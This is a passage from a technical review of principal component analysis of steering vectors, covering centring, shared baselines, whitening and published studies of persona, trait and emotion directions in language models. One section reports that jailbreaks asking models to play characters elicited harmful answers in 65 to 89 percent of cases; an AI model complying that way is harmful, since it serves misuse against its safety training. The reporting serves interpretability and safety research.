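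The rival explanations are easier to believe for mental disorders than for intelligence. The diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode and for generalised anxiety disorder both include insomnia, fatigue, poor concentration and agitation, so the manual itself creates the kind of overlap Thomson described. Across pairs of disorders, the number of shared symptoms correlated at 0.62 with how strongly the disorders correlated. Symptoms also cause one another, as when insomnia leads to fatigue, and they rarely relieve one another, so nearly all of these influences are positive. Van Bork and colleagues add that for every model with a general factor, there is a network of direct links between symptoms that fits equally well.

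The choice matters for treatment. Caspi and colleagues advised researchers to assume by default that causes and treatments relate first to *p*, and only then to particular disorders. That advice makes no sense if *p* is merely the variance that the disorders share. Van Bork and colleagues recommend testing it with experimental interventions where possible. *Recommendations for adjudicating among alternative structural models of psychopathology* (Waldman and colleagues, 2023) proposes criteria to use alongside statistical fit. A later defence, *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)*, reports that *p* behaved much the same in data from a long-running twin study however the researchers modelled it. This eases the worry about choosing between factor models, but overlapping symptoms, or symptoms that cause one another, could produce an equally stable *p*.

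## Principal components of steering vectors: what the arithmetic guarantees

The disputes over intelligence, personality and mental disorders all begin with a table of people's scores. In a principal component analysis of steering vectors, every vector comes from the same model, and the numbers in the table are coordinates in that model's activation space. Most of the algebra is the same, but a researcher who builds the vectors makes choices that a psychologist analyzing test scores never has to make, and some of these choices can create or destroy a dominant PC1.

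### Coordinates in place of people

A test is a list of scores with one entry per pupil. A trait vector is a list with one entry per coordinate, commonly several thousand of them. Cosines take the place of correlations:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Here $a\cdot b$ is the dot product (multiply matching coordinates and add the results) and $\|a\|$ is the length of $a$. The correlation between two tests is the cosine of the angle between their lists of standardised scores. The pupils' vocabulary and arithmetic scores correlate at 0.8, so the two lists are 37 degrees apart.

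The *Gram matrix*, the table of dot products between all pairs of vectors, replaces the correlation matrix. If every vector has length one, its entries are cosines. If the cosines are all positive, PC1's weights all have the same sign. The lower bound on PC1's share still holds, with the mean cosine in place of the mean correlation. The sum of the trait vectors, weighted by PC1's weights, is a direction in activation space. Researchers can add that direction to the model's activations to test its effect, which they can't do with a pupil's PC1 total.

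Pupils are a sample, so testing more of them gives a better estimate of the correlations. But a model has a fixed set of coordinates, so a better estimate of a cosine has to come from more prompts.

### From prompts to components

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built vectors for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility (accepting correction from people), power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts (standing instructions to the model) that called for the trait and five that called for its opposite. They combined each prompt with the same 30 questions, such as "Is it ever okay to lie?", and recorded the activations at one layer just before the model began to answer.

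That gave 150 activation vectors on each side. They averaged each side, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the difference to length one. The questions are the same on both sides, so their average effect cancels. Whatever differs between the two sets of prompts remains, including the trait and any incidental difference in wording.

Steering vectors can change considerably with the prompts or speakers used to compute them. When Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt their vectors from three prompts per side instead of five, the new vectors had an average cosine of 0.94 with the originals, but the lowest was 0.68. With paraphrased prompts, the average was 0.88 and the lowest 0.65. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) similarly tested emotion directions in a speech model, computing one set from five speakers and another from five others. The two anger directions had a cosine of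 0.65 with each other, while anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60. A cosine of 0.60 between two traits is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how similar separate estimates of the same trait are.

The next step is to stack the vectors in a table, one row per trait, and decompose it. Longer vectors have more influence on PC1. Suppose five trait vectors are mutually perpendicular, one with length three and the others with length one. Without rescaling, PC1 points along the long vector and explains 9/13, or 69 percent, of the total squared length. If every vector is scaled to length one, each component explains 20 percent.

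Some researchers also use principal component analysis earlier, to find the vector for a single trait. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), whose EasySteer toolkit implements several extraction methods, describe running the analysis on the differences between matched pairs of examples. The sign of the resulting direction is arbitrary, so they flip it if the examples that show the trait score lower along the direction than those that don't.

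### What centring removes

Suppose ten unit vectors have a cosine of 0.5 between every pair. Each row of their Gram matrix adds up to 1 + 9(0.5) = 5.5, which is the first eigenvalue. The eigenvalues total 10, so PC1 explains 55 percent, and the other nine components explain 5 percent each. An analyst who saw these figures for ten character traits could easily conclude that the model has one general disposition.

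*Mean-centring* subtracts the average of the ten vectors from each one. The large eigenvalue drops to zero, and the other nine stay at 0.5. The total falls from 10 to 4.5, so each of the nine remaining components explains 11 percent of the variance. Because they all tie, software will return an arbitrary direction as PC1.

Honeine (2014), in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*, sets out the algebra. If $C$ is the table of average products of coordinates before centring and $\mu$ is the average vector, the centred table is

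$$C_c = C-\mu\mu^{\top}$$

For unit vectors, the squared length of $\mu$ is the average of all the entries in the Gram matrix. In the example this is 0.55, which is also the lower bound on PC1's share before centring. Centring therefore removes exactly the part of the total that positive cosines had guaranteed to PC1.

Without centring, "variance explained" is a share of the vectors' total squared length, measured from the origin. *Principal Component Analysis for Multivariate Extremes* (2026) notes that the first component then tends to line up with the average vector. Nunes (2026), in *Large Signal Libraries*, a research note on combining thousands of trading signals, gives the exact conditions for this alignment. The vectors must have more squared length along their average than along any other direction, and their components along the average must be uncorrelated with their components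 perpendicular to it. With centring, PC1 is the direction along which the traits differ most from one another.

A centred PC1 also can't look like a general factor, with every trait on the same side. Centred vectors sum to zero, so their positions along any component do too, and some traits must fall on each side. Honeine notes that the Perron–Frobenius guarantee of weights that all have the same sign no longer holds after centring. A plot of traits along a centred PC1 will therefore always have two opposite ends, however similar the traits are. The useful information is which traits fall at each end, such as cruelty at one and kindness at the other.

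The equivalent step for the pupils would be to subtract each pupil's average over the three standardised tests from that pupil's scores. PC1 would then contrast puzzles with the two school subjects and explain 70 percent of the remaining variance. Psychologists don't look for *g* this way because the subtraction removes overall performance.

Brain-imaging researchers have debated the same problem. In *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, Garrido and colleagues (2013) simulated patterns of brain response to faces and to houses that correlated at 0.3. After they subtracted the average of the two patterns, the correlation was −1, as it always is with two conditions. They warn against treating these negative correlations as evidence of opposite responses, and in most cases they recommend not subtracting the average. For ten vectors with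 equal cosines, subtracting their average turns every cosine into −1/9, whether it started at 0.5 or at 0.

The average can also reflect a real effect. *HeadEdit* (2026) describes a steering method that computes the main directions among many pairs of contrasting examples. In a test of whether models call an external tool when they should, centring removed part of a contrast that all the pairs shared and that was useful for steering. Whether centring discards a finding or an artefact depends on why the vectors had a large average.

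### A shared baseline

Many researchers build a whole set of vectors by subtracting the same neutral condition from each of the others. Let $x_i$ be the average activation in condition $i$ and $b$ the average in the baseline, so that the vector for condition $i$ is $x_i - b$. Suppose that all of these averages vary independently around the same centre, with the same total variance $\sigma^2$. Nothing then connects one condition with another. But each vector contains $-b$, so

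$$E[(x_i-b)\cdot(x_j-b)]=\sigma^2, \qquad E\|x_i-b\|^2 = 2\sigma^2$$

where $E$ is the expected value. The expected cosine is about $\sigma^2/2\sigma^2$, or 0.5. If the variation is spread over many dimensions, nearly every pair will be close to that figure.

The CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/Dunnett* warns that subtracting the same control score from two conditions makes the two differences correlate at 0.5. Statisticians have long corrected for this with Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with one control. The University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Dunnett's Test* uses the same 0.5 in its simulations with equal group sizes. Ten unrelated conditions with one shared baseline would therefore reproduce the ten-vector example, with an uncentred PC1 share of 55 percent.

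The effect shrinks if the baseline is averaged over more material. If the baseline's variance is $\beta$ times that of a condition, the expected cosine is $\beta/(1+\beta)$. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) computed vectors for 500 concepts, each from a single prompt, and subtracted a baseline averaged over 100 unrelated words. If the words were independent and equally variable, $\beta$ would be 1/100 and the expected cosine about 0.01. The actual average cosine was 0.032.

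Averaging reduces noise in the baseline, but it doesn't help if the baseline is unusual in some consistent way. Geneticists met this problem when they measured how switching off a gene changes a cell's activity compared with untreated control cells. *Diversity by Design* (2025) found that when the controls differ systematically from all the treated cells, each treatment's effect correlates strongly with the average effect of all treatments. Always predicting the average effect then scores well, even though it uses no information about the specific gene. *OCCAM* (2026) addresses the noise, though not the consistent difference, by splitting the control cells and subtracting a different control average from each of the two profiles being compared. The same method would work for steering vectors.

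Centring removes the baseline, because $(x_i-b)-(\bar x-b)=x_i-\bar x$, where $\bar x$ is the average over conditions. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average activation on neutral texts from the averages for 27 emotions, then mean-centred the vectors before their analysis. The neutral texts therefore have no influence on their components. But centring would also have removed anything the 27 emotions had in common. Skipping the centring would keep any common disposition, but with a single shared baseline we couldn't distinguish it from a peculiarity of the baseline.

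Vectors can also be built from the same voices or from overlapping prompts. The speech-model study first built all its emotion directions from the same ten voices. When it compared directions built from different voices, it found that about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from the speakers. In Nghiem and colleagues' set, one of the prompts for the opposite of power-seeking describes the model as "fully corrigible and deferential to human oversight". Corrigibility is another of the seven traits, so part of the negative cosine between it and power-seeking comes from the prompts. The same problem arises when insomnia appears in the criteria for both depression and anxiety.

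### Which end of a trait is positive

When a vector is the difference between a trait and its opposite, the researcher chooses its sign. A dishonesty vector, for example, is the honesty vector multiplied by −1. Nghiem and colleagues named four traits by their desirable ends and three (power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence) by ends they considered undesirable. In all four models they studied, the average cosine was positive within each group and negative between the groups, ranging from −0.20 to −0.45.

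That pattern contains no more information than a positive manifold would, although it looks like an opposition between good and bad. The reported averages imply that reversing the vectors for the three undesirable traits would make nearly all 21 cosines positive in three of the four models. The exception is Qwen 2.5 7B, where the undesirable traits were almost unrelated to one another, with an average cosine of 0.007.

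As with test scores, reversing vectors never changes the uncentred eigenvalues. It can change the eigenvalues after centring, because the average depends on the signs. The table shows the same ten vectors with cosines of 0.5, some of them reversed before the analysis.

| Vectors reversed | PC1, uncentred | PC1, centred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 11% |
| 1 | 55% | 37% |
| 2 | 55% | 48% |
| 3 | 55% | 54% |
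| 5 | 55% | 58% |

Centring the steering vectors for ten virtues leaves no leading component. Naming five of the same traits as vices reverses their vectors, so the ten vectors nearly cancel in the average and centring removes little. The first component then explains 58 percent of the variance, with the virtues on one side and the vices on the other, even though the model and the ten axes are the same.

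The balance of a trait list therefore matters. If a list mixes good and bad traits, as many do, a centred analysis will keep most of what the good traits share. The list should also not include both ends of one axis. If a researcher builds the honesty and dishonesty vectors as opposites, their cosine is −1, and the analysis counts that axis twice.

A trait vector can be flipped to represent the opposite trait only if it was computed by comparing the two traits. If cruelty and kindness are each compared with neutral text instead, their vectors are separate measurements and could have a positive cosine, for example if both kinds of text are more emotional than the neutral text.

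### Scores along overlapping directions

Researchers also use trait vectors to measure changes in a model's activations. They project the change onto each trait direction and analyse the resulting scores. Nghiem and colleagues did this for fine-tuning. They measured the change in a model's average activations on 115 neutral prompts from their starting point, which they call drift, and projected it onto the seven directions. Each fine-tuning run then had seven scores, much as a pupil has three.

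The scores will correlate even if the drift is random, because the rulers overlap. The score for trait $i$ is $d_i\cdot\Delta h$, where $d_i$ is the trait's direction and $\Delta h$ the drift. If the drift varies equally in every direction, with variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(d_i\cdot\Delta h,\; d_j\cdot\Delta h)=\sigma^2\, d_i\cdot d_j=\sigma^2 G_{ij}$$

where $G$ is the Gram matrix of the trait directions. A component analysis of the scores then gives the same shares as an analysis of the directions themselves. Two rulers with a cosine of 0.5 produce scores that correlate at 0.5, and PC1 explains 75 percent of their variance although the model has moved at random.

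*Gram-whitening* corrects for this by multiplying each list of scores by $G^{-1/2}$, the inverse square root of the Gram matrix. In the two-ruler example, the components are the sum and the difference of the scores, with eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5. Whitening divides the first by $\sqrt{1.5}$ and the second by $\sqrt{0.5}$, so that under random drift each accounts for 50 percent of the variance. Geometrically, it replaces the overlapping rulers with perpendicular ones that cover the same space.

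The table shows this effect in Nghiem and colleagues' data. Each model has 12 drift vectors, from four datasets and three repetitions. The first column gives the minimum for PC1 that the reported cosines imply for random drift over an unlimited number of runs. The second comes from the researchers' simulation, which randomized the direction of each real drift vector but kept its length.

| Model | Random drift, floor | Random drift, 95th percentile | Observed PC1 | PC1 after whitening |
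|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 46% | 68.1% | 84.6% | 67.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 43% | 66.5% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30% | 64.0% | 91.9% | 89.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 78.0% | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| All four pooled | – | 54.5% | 78.6% | 56.9% |

The observed PC1 explains 78.6 percent of the variance, whereas each component would explain about 14 percent if the seven scores were unrelated. Random drift alone can produce a large PC1, with a 95th percentile of 54.5 percent (the pooled row), but the observed value is 24 points higher. The overlap between the rulers therefore accounts for a good part of PC1's size in these data but not all of it, as Nghiem and colleagues conclude. The 54.5 percent comes from unwhitened scores, so it is comparable to 78.6 percent and not to the whitened figure of 56.9 percent, because whitened random drift would have a smaller first component.

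Whitening amplifies measurement error when two trait directions nearly coincide. At a cosine of 0.95, the eigenvalue for their difference is 0.05, so whitening multiplies that component, and any error in measuring it, by about 4.5. Whitening also corrects only for the overlap between trait directions. If every kind of fine-tuning, harmful or harmless, pushed a model in the same direction, PC1 would remain after whitening, just as it would if the model had acquired a bad character.

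### What unrelated vectors give

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the distribution of their cosine, which has mean 0 and variance $1/d$ in $d$ dimensions. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses this distribution as its baseline for three models, where the standard deviation is between 0.014 and 0.018. It counts any cosine more than two standard deviations above zero as higher than chance.

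A cosine of 0.04 passes that test. The test is a reasonable way to show that two vectors aren't random, but it is a very weak test of a common disposition, since a shared baseline alone can produce cosines of 0.5. Real activations also don't fill their space evenly. The 500 concept vectors in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* have 5,376 coordinates, so cosines between random directions would have a standard deviation of 0.014. The actual standard deviation was 0.281, which random directions would give in about 13 dimensions. Similar concepts presumably account for some of that spread.

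The share that each principal component explains depends much more on the number of vectors than on the number of dimensions. If $n$ vectors of equal length are perpendicular, each component explains $1/n$ of the total sum of squares before centring. Centring removes one component and leaves $n-1$ equal ones.

| Unrelated vectors | PC1, uncentred | PC1, centred | Any three components, uncentred | Any three components, centred |
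|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 25% | 60% | 75% |
| 7 | 14% | 17% | 43% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% | 30% | 33% |
| 27 | 4% | 4% | 11% | 12% |

Three components would explain 75 percent of the variance in five centred vectors even if the five traits were unrelated, so that figure isn't evidence of a simple structure. Random vectors would give slightly higher percentages than the table, because their cosines aren't exactly zero. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses between 377 and 463 role vectors per model, which stand for different characters the model can play. It reports that, after centring, only 4 to 19 components are needed to explain 70 percent of the variance. Unrelated vectors would have needed more than 260, so that result can't come from having too few vectors.

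Unequal lengths raise the chance level further. Twelve perpendicular drift vectors of equal length would give PC1 8 or 9 percent of the variance. When Nghiem and colleagues randomised the directions of their drift vectors in the full activation space but kept the lengths, the 95th percentile for PC1's share was between 12.8 and 24.2 percent, depending on the model. The observed shares were 36.9 to 77.9 percent.

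*Parallel analysis* compares the observed eigenvalues with those of random, uncorrelated data of the same shape. This accounts for the number of vectors and, if the simulation preserves them, their lengths, but not for a shared baseline, because the random vectors have none. A stricter simulation would shuffle the trait labels among the non-baseline texts, rebuild every vector from the model's own activations, and then subtract the same baseline, centre and scale exactly as in the real analysis. If the shuffled labels give a PC1 as large as the real labels do, its size is not evidence about the traits.

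## What published analyses of persona, trait and emotion vectors found

The published analyses use between 5 and 463 vectors, and most centre them before PCA. The PC1 share expected by chance falls as the number of vectors grows, so a share of 30 percent is close to chance for a handful of vectors but about a hundred times chance for several hundred.

### Characters and the Assistant Axis

The largest set comes from *The Assistant Axis*. The paper examines where a chatbot's default character, the helpful assistant, sits among the other characters it can play. It covers three open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With help from another model, the researchers wrote a list of 275 roles, such as *gamer*, *oracle* and *hive*, and five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses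 per role. A role vector is the average activation at a middle layer over a role's responses.

Before averaging, a judge model sorted the responses by whether the responding model had fully taken on the role or still described itself as an AI. Each group with at least ten responses got its own vector, so a role such as *robot* could have two. This produced 448 vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama.

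The researchers subtracted the average role vector and ran a principal component analysis. Four components explained 70 percent of the variance in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. PC1 must explain at least the average share of those components, which is 17.5 percent for Gemma, 8.8 percent for Qwen and only 3.7 percent for Llama. If the vectors were unrelated, it would explain 0.2 or 0.3 percent. This baseline is a little too low, since two vectors for the same role are presumably similar. But even if every vector had an exact duplicate, unrelated roles would need well over a hundred components to reach 70 percent.

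The researchers named each component by looking at the roles with the highest and lowest cosines with it. Gemma's PC1 has *bohemian*, *trickster* and *bard* at one end and *engineer*, *analyst* and *researcher* at the other. Llama's runs from *ghost*, *hermit* and *wraith* to *interpreter*, *tutor* and *evaluator*. The roles' positions on PC1 correlate above 0.92 between every pair of models. Later components are less similar across models. PC2 contrasts collective beings such as *swarm* and *hive* with individuals such as *teenager* in Qwen and Llama, but in Gemma it runs from informal to systematic roles. Gemma's PC3 is almost unrelated to PC3 in the other two models.

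The default assistant's activations lay near one end of PC1, 3 percent of the way in from the most extreme role, but somewhere in the middle on each of the next nine components. The researchers therefore interpreted PC1 as similarity to the Assistant.

The design probably strengthens this axis. A model playing an analyst tends to keep calling itself an AI, because the job is close to what it already does, while a model playing a ghost does not. The researchers kept both kinds of response and gave each its own vector, so their set has a built-in contrast between answers that keep the assistant's identity and answers that drop it.

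The style of the responses matters too, because each vector averages over the text of the answers, and a bard writes differently from a reviewer. The researchers gave the same responses to the base version of Gemma, which has had no training as an assistant. Its role vectors had cosines above 0.99 with the originals, and the two PC1s had a cosine of 0.93. They conclude that the axis probably comes from the model's pretraining text. That may be right, but an axis that tracked the kind of text a model is reading would also be similar in both models.

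For their experiments, the researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average of all the fully played roles, without using PC1. Its cosine with PC1 at the middle layer is above 0.71 in all three models, which is far beyond chance but allows an angle of up to 45 degrees. The researchers recommend this contrast to anyone repeating the work, because PC1 may be a different axis in another model. A contrast vector always measures the difference that the researcher specified in advance.

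### What moving along the Assistant Axis does

Steering experiments show that the direction affects behaviour. Without steering, Qwen named Alibaba as its developer when prompted to act as an economist and say where it came from. When its activations were pushed away from the Assistant end, it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma both produced mystical, theatrical prose.

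The researchers also tried 1,100 *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, which told the model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. These worked between 65 and 89 percent of the time, while the same requests without a character got harmful answers at most 4.5 percent of the time. Steering towards the Assistant made harmful answers much less common. In Qwen and Llama, a milder intervention, which acts only when the activation along the axis falls below a set minimum, cut harmful responses by nearly 60 percent without lowering the models' overall scores on four capability tests.

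This is good evidence that the axis influences how far a model takes on other characters, but weaker evidence for a general axis of good and bad. In one experiment, a model first answered an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful request. Its position on the axis during the first answer had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful replies, so position accounted for 15 to 27 percent of the variance in that rate. *Angel* and *demon* are about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful replies. The researchers think that leaving the Assistant persona "opens up the possibility" of harmful traits, which does not require every departure to be harmful.

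They also repeated the analysis with 240 character traits in place of roles. Each trait vector was the difference between responses that showed the trait and responses to prompts that discouraged it. Four components were enough to explain 70 percent of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, and seven were enough in Llama. PC1 therefore explains at least 17.5 percent in Gemma and Qwen and at least 10 percent in Llama, compared with about 0.4 percent for unrelated vectors. In Gemma, PC1 separates *methodical*, *calm* and *conscientious* from *edgy*, *whimsical* and *goofy*. In Llama, it is closer to a moral axis, with *diplomatic* and *supportive* opposite *petty* and *bitter*.

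The trait list includes near-opposites such as *methodical* and *disorganized*, and such pairs raise the share of variance explained by whichever component they fall on. Even so, whimsy and goofiness are not really vices, and the researchers describe the common pattern across models as running from conscientious to impulsive.

### 385 traits rated by the public

When a model generates the list of traits for a study, the list may lean towards the researchers' interests. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) instead took its traits from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers rated fictional characters on scales such as *cowardly–brave*. It kept 385 scales after removing those for age, appearance, occupation and similar attributes, and those that yielded too few usable responses.

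Each vector in Qwen 2.5 7B came from contrasting the two ends of a scale. For *cunning*, the system prompt told the model that it was Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning", and asked how he would act in a given situation. At each end, the model played the five characters whom the public had rated most extreme, answering three times in each of ten situations. A judge model discarded answers that didn't clearly show the trait, and the vector was the difference between the averages at the two ends.

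Among 54 scales with one morally objectionable end, the model produced too few clear examples of that end on 18 when the prompt named only the trait. When the prompt also named a character, it produced enough on all 54. Safety training had evidently made the model reluctant to play a plainly cruel or dishonest character. A study that used trait words alone would therefore lose many of the scales most relevant to a good-versus-bad axis.

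PC1 explained 37 percent of the variance, PC2 22 percent and PC3 less than 10 percent, compared with about 0.3 percent per component for unrelated vectors. The scales most strongly associated with PC1 included *knowledgeable–ignorant*, *precise–vague* and *diligent–lazy*, and Geng and colleagues interpreted it as intellectual competence. PC2 covered warmth and pleasantness, with scales such as *warm–cold*, *cruel–kind* and *joyful–miserable*. In 1968, Rosenberg and colleagues found two similar dimensions in people's judgements of trait words, one running from socially good to socially bad and the other from intellectually good to intellectually bad.

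This is the clearest evidence in these studies against a single leading axis of goodness. Knowledge and kindness are both desirable, but in this model they lie along perpendicular components, with kindness mainly on the one that explains less variance.

Centring makes almost no difference here. Which end of a scale comes first is arbitrary, so the vectors largely cancel when averaged, and their mean is 6.8 percent as long as a typical vector. The individual cosines are large but of both signs, so their mean is only 0.003 even though the traits are related. Geng and colleagues report a *participation ratio* of 5.16, which means that the variance is as concentrated as it would be in about five equal components. If the vectors are equally long, this implies a typical absolute cosine of about 0.44. PC1 must then explain at least 19 percent of the variance, by the lower bound that uses squared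 cosines.

Geng and colleagues also compared the model's correlations between traits with those from the public's ratings. Across 73,920 trait pairs, the two sets correlate at 0.77, and at 0.61 after PC1 is removed from the vectors. So the agreement extends well beyond one dominant axis.

Part of this agreement, however, comes from the prompts. The prompts for the 385 scales had 3,850 places for characters but used only 877 different characters, so each appeared more than four times on average. If the public rates a character as both warm and friendly, that character can appear in the prompts for both traits and make the two vectors more similar. On the 220 scales that worked with every kind of prompt, the agreement was 0.78 when the prompts included characters and traits and 0.64 when they included traits alone, so most of the structure doesn't depend on the shared characters.

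The evidence comes from one small model, and the researchers did not test whether the model uses these directions when it writes.

### Five vectors for the Big Five

Small sets of vectors are much harder to interpret. For each of the Big Five personality traits, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, subtracted average activations on text labelled low in the trait from those on text labelled high, then combined the differences from several layers into one vector.

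| Model | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 53.1% | 27.5% | 15.6% | 96.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 53.8% | 29.1% | 13.5% | 96.4% |
| Ministral 24B | 55.6% | 27.0% | 13.3% | 95.9% |
| Qwen 14B | 50.2% | 26.0% | 17.2% | 93.4% |
| *Five unrelated vectors, centred* | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |

Bhandari and colleagues conclude from the totals that personality differences "concentrate in a shared, low-dimensional subspace". The totals are less impressive than they look, because chance alone would give 75 percent. PC1, at about twice its chance level, is better evidence that the five vectors are related.

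The null is 75 percent only if the five vectors were centred. The description of the method doesn't say whether they were, but a table of cosines between them suggests that they probably were. Centred vectors with those cosines would give 50 percent for PC1 and 93 percent for the first three components, close to the Qwen figures. Without centring, the first three components would explain only about 87 percent, which fits none of the four models.

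The signs of the cosines also depend on which end of a trait it is named for. Agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness all have positive cosines with one another, from 0.04 to 0.68, and neuroticism has negative cosines with all four, from −0.41 to −0.55. In the centred analysis, PC1 has neuroticism at one end and the four desirable traits at the other, so it looks like an axis from unhealthy to healthy personality.

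If we score neuroticism in reverse, as emotional stability, all ten cosines become positive, with a mean of 0.39. The five traits then form a positive manifold like the one behind the proposed general factor of human personality. The uncentred PC1 still explains 52 percent. But centring now removes much of what the traits have in common. The centred PC1, which had looked like a good-versus-bad axis, now contrasts two pairs of desirable traits, conscientiousness and agreeableness against extraversion and openness, and its share falls from 50 to 44 percent.

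The overlap between vectors helps steering. When Bhandari and colleagues forced all five vectors to be perpendicular, steering worked much less well, so they separated only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. They suggest that the overlapping part carries shared meaning the model needs to respond sensibly. That is consistent with a common cause, but also with several traits relying on some of the same features of language, as in a sampling model.

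### Emotions in stories

Emotion vectors produce the most consistent first component. In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. PC1 tracked *valence* (how pleasant an emotion is) and explained about 27 percent of the variance. PC2 tracked *arousal* (how activated a person feels) and explained about 14 percent.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction on the base version of Gemma 2 27B. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, 12 for each combination of an emotion and one of 100 topics. Each vector is the average activation for one emotion minus the average over all 171 emotions, so the vectors are already centred. Hollowell then removed the main directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral dialogues, as the original study had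 done.

PC1 explained 26.7 percent of the variance, PC2 13.4 percent and PC3 11.6 percent. On the 45 emotions with published human ratings, PC1 correlated with valence at 0.72 (0.81 in Claude) and PC2 with arousal at 0.67 (0.66 in Claude). PC1's share is very close in the two models, even though they come from different companies and one has had no assistant training. Both models processed stories that Claude wrote to the same design, which may explain some of the agreement.

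The expected share of variance explained by PC1 is 0.6 percent for 171 unrelated vectors, but that baseline is far too low for a list full of near-synonyms. *Afraid* and *scared* have a cosine of 0.987, and *joyful* and *happy* 0.977. Hollowell sorted the emotions into ten families of 4 to 32 members. If the vectors within each family were identical and unrelated to those in the other nine, PC1 would still explain about 20 percent. Real families are looser than that, so this is a generous allowance for synonyms, and the observed 26.7 percent is only modestly higher. The match between PC1's order of the emotions and the order people give them is better evidence for a valence axis.

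PC1's share of the variance also depends on the layer. It peaked at 43 percent at layer 10 of 46 and fell to about 27 percent in layers 27 to 34, which include the layer Hollowell had chosen in advance. PC1's match with human valence ratings was higher in those later layers, averaging 0.74, compared with 0.47 in the first 12 layers. A researcher who picked the layer where PC1 was largest would therefore have picked one where it was a poor measure of valence.

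Some of the structure comes from the words themselves. A language model turns each word fragment into a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, before any layer processes it. When Hollowell built the emotion vectors from these embeddings alone, PC1 explained 23.1 percent of the variance and correlated with human valence ratings at 0.48. The stories were written to avoid naming their emotion, but happy and unhappy stories still use different words, so a sizeable first component exists before the model does any computation on them. The correlation for arousal was only 0.18 at this stage, against 0.67 later, so the network must compute arousal from context.

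The match between arousal and PC2 is also fragile. Hollowell did not count it as replicated, because it appeared only in the later layers and with the full list of emotions. In about two thirds of random subsets of 27 emotions, arousal no longer matched PC2. This probably explains why Sun and colleagues, who used 27 emotions, found a single component for valence but not for arousal. The list of emotions changes the result, while the geometry in the model stays the same.

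### Six emotions in pictures and text

In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) narrowed the list to six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They used three models that accept both pictures and text, and seven sources of material, including stories, photographs of faces and generated scenes, which gave 21 sets of six vectors. They subtracted the average over the six emotions and removed directions found in neutral material.

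In the 21 sets, PC1 explained 30 to 46 percent of the variance, and the first two components together explained 55 to 75 percent. Six unrelated vectors would give 20 and 40 percent. PC1's share is higher than for 171 emotions, but it is only 1.5 to 2.3 times the chance level. Without centring, six unrelated emotions measured from one shared neutral baseline would have given PC1 58 percent, more than in any of the 21 sets.

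PC1 matched human valence ratings fairly consistently, while PC2's match with arousal varied a lot between sources. With only six emotions, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Only one of the six is clearly pleasant, so a valence axis here mostly separates happiness from the other five.

Xing and colleagues found that the arrangement of the six emotions relative to one another depended more on the source of the material than on the model. They compared arrangements using a similarity score that is 1 when two are identical. The median was 0.95 for different models with the same source and 0.66 for the same model with different sources. One collection of face photographs placed disgust closer to happiness and fear closer to anger, while most other sources put disgust near anger and fear near surprise, so the arrangement partly reflects the source material.

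Within one model, the text vector and the picture vector for the same emotion had a cosine of only 0.15 to 0.31. But adding vectors from stories to a model's activations as it processed a face changed how it interpreted the expression about as effectively as adding vectors from pictures. Steering changed the emotion that Qwen3-VL named on 47 percent of photographs, but the gender it named on only 2 percent. Two directions that barely overlap can therefore have similar effects, so a low cosine does not by itself show that two behaviours have separate causes.

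### How the leading axis depends on the list

| Vectors | Number | PC1 | PC1 if unrelated | Reading of PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles, *The Assistant Axis* | 377–463 | at least 4–18% | 0.2–0.3% | Assistant-like against fantastical |
| Traits, *The Assistant Axis* | about 240 | at least 10–18% | 0.4% | Conscientious against impulsive |
| Traits, Geng and colleagues | 385 | 37% | 0.3% | Intellectual competence |
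| Big Five, Bhandari and colleagues | 5 | 50–56% | 25% | Neuroticism against the rest, from one table of cosines |
| Emotions, Hollowell | 171 | 27% | 0.6% | Valence |
| Emotions, Xing and colleagues | 6 | 30–46% | 20% | Mostly valence |

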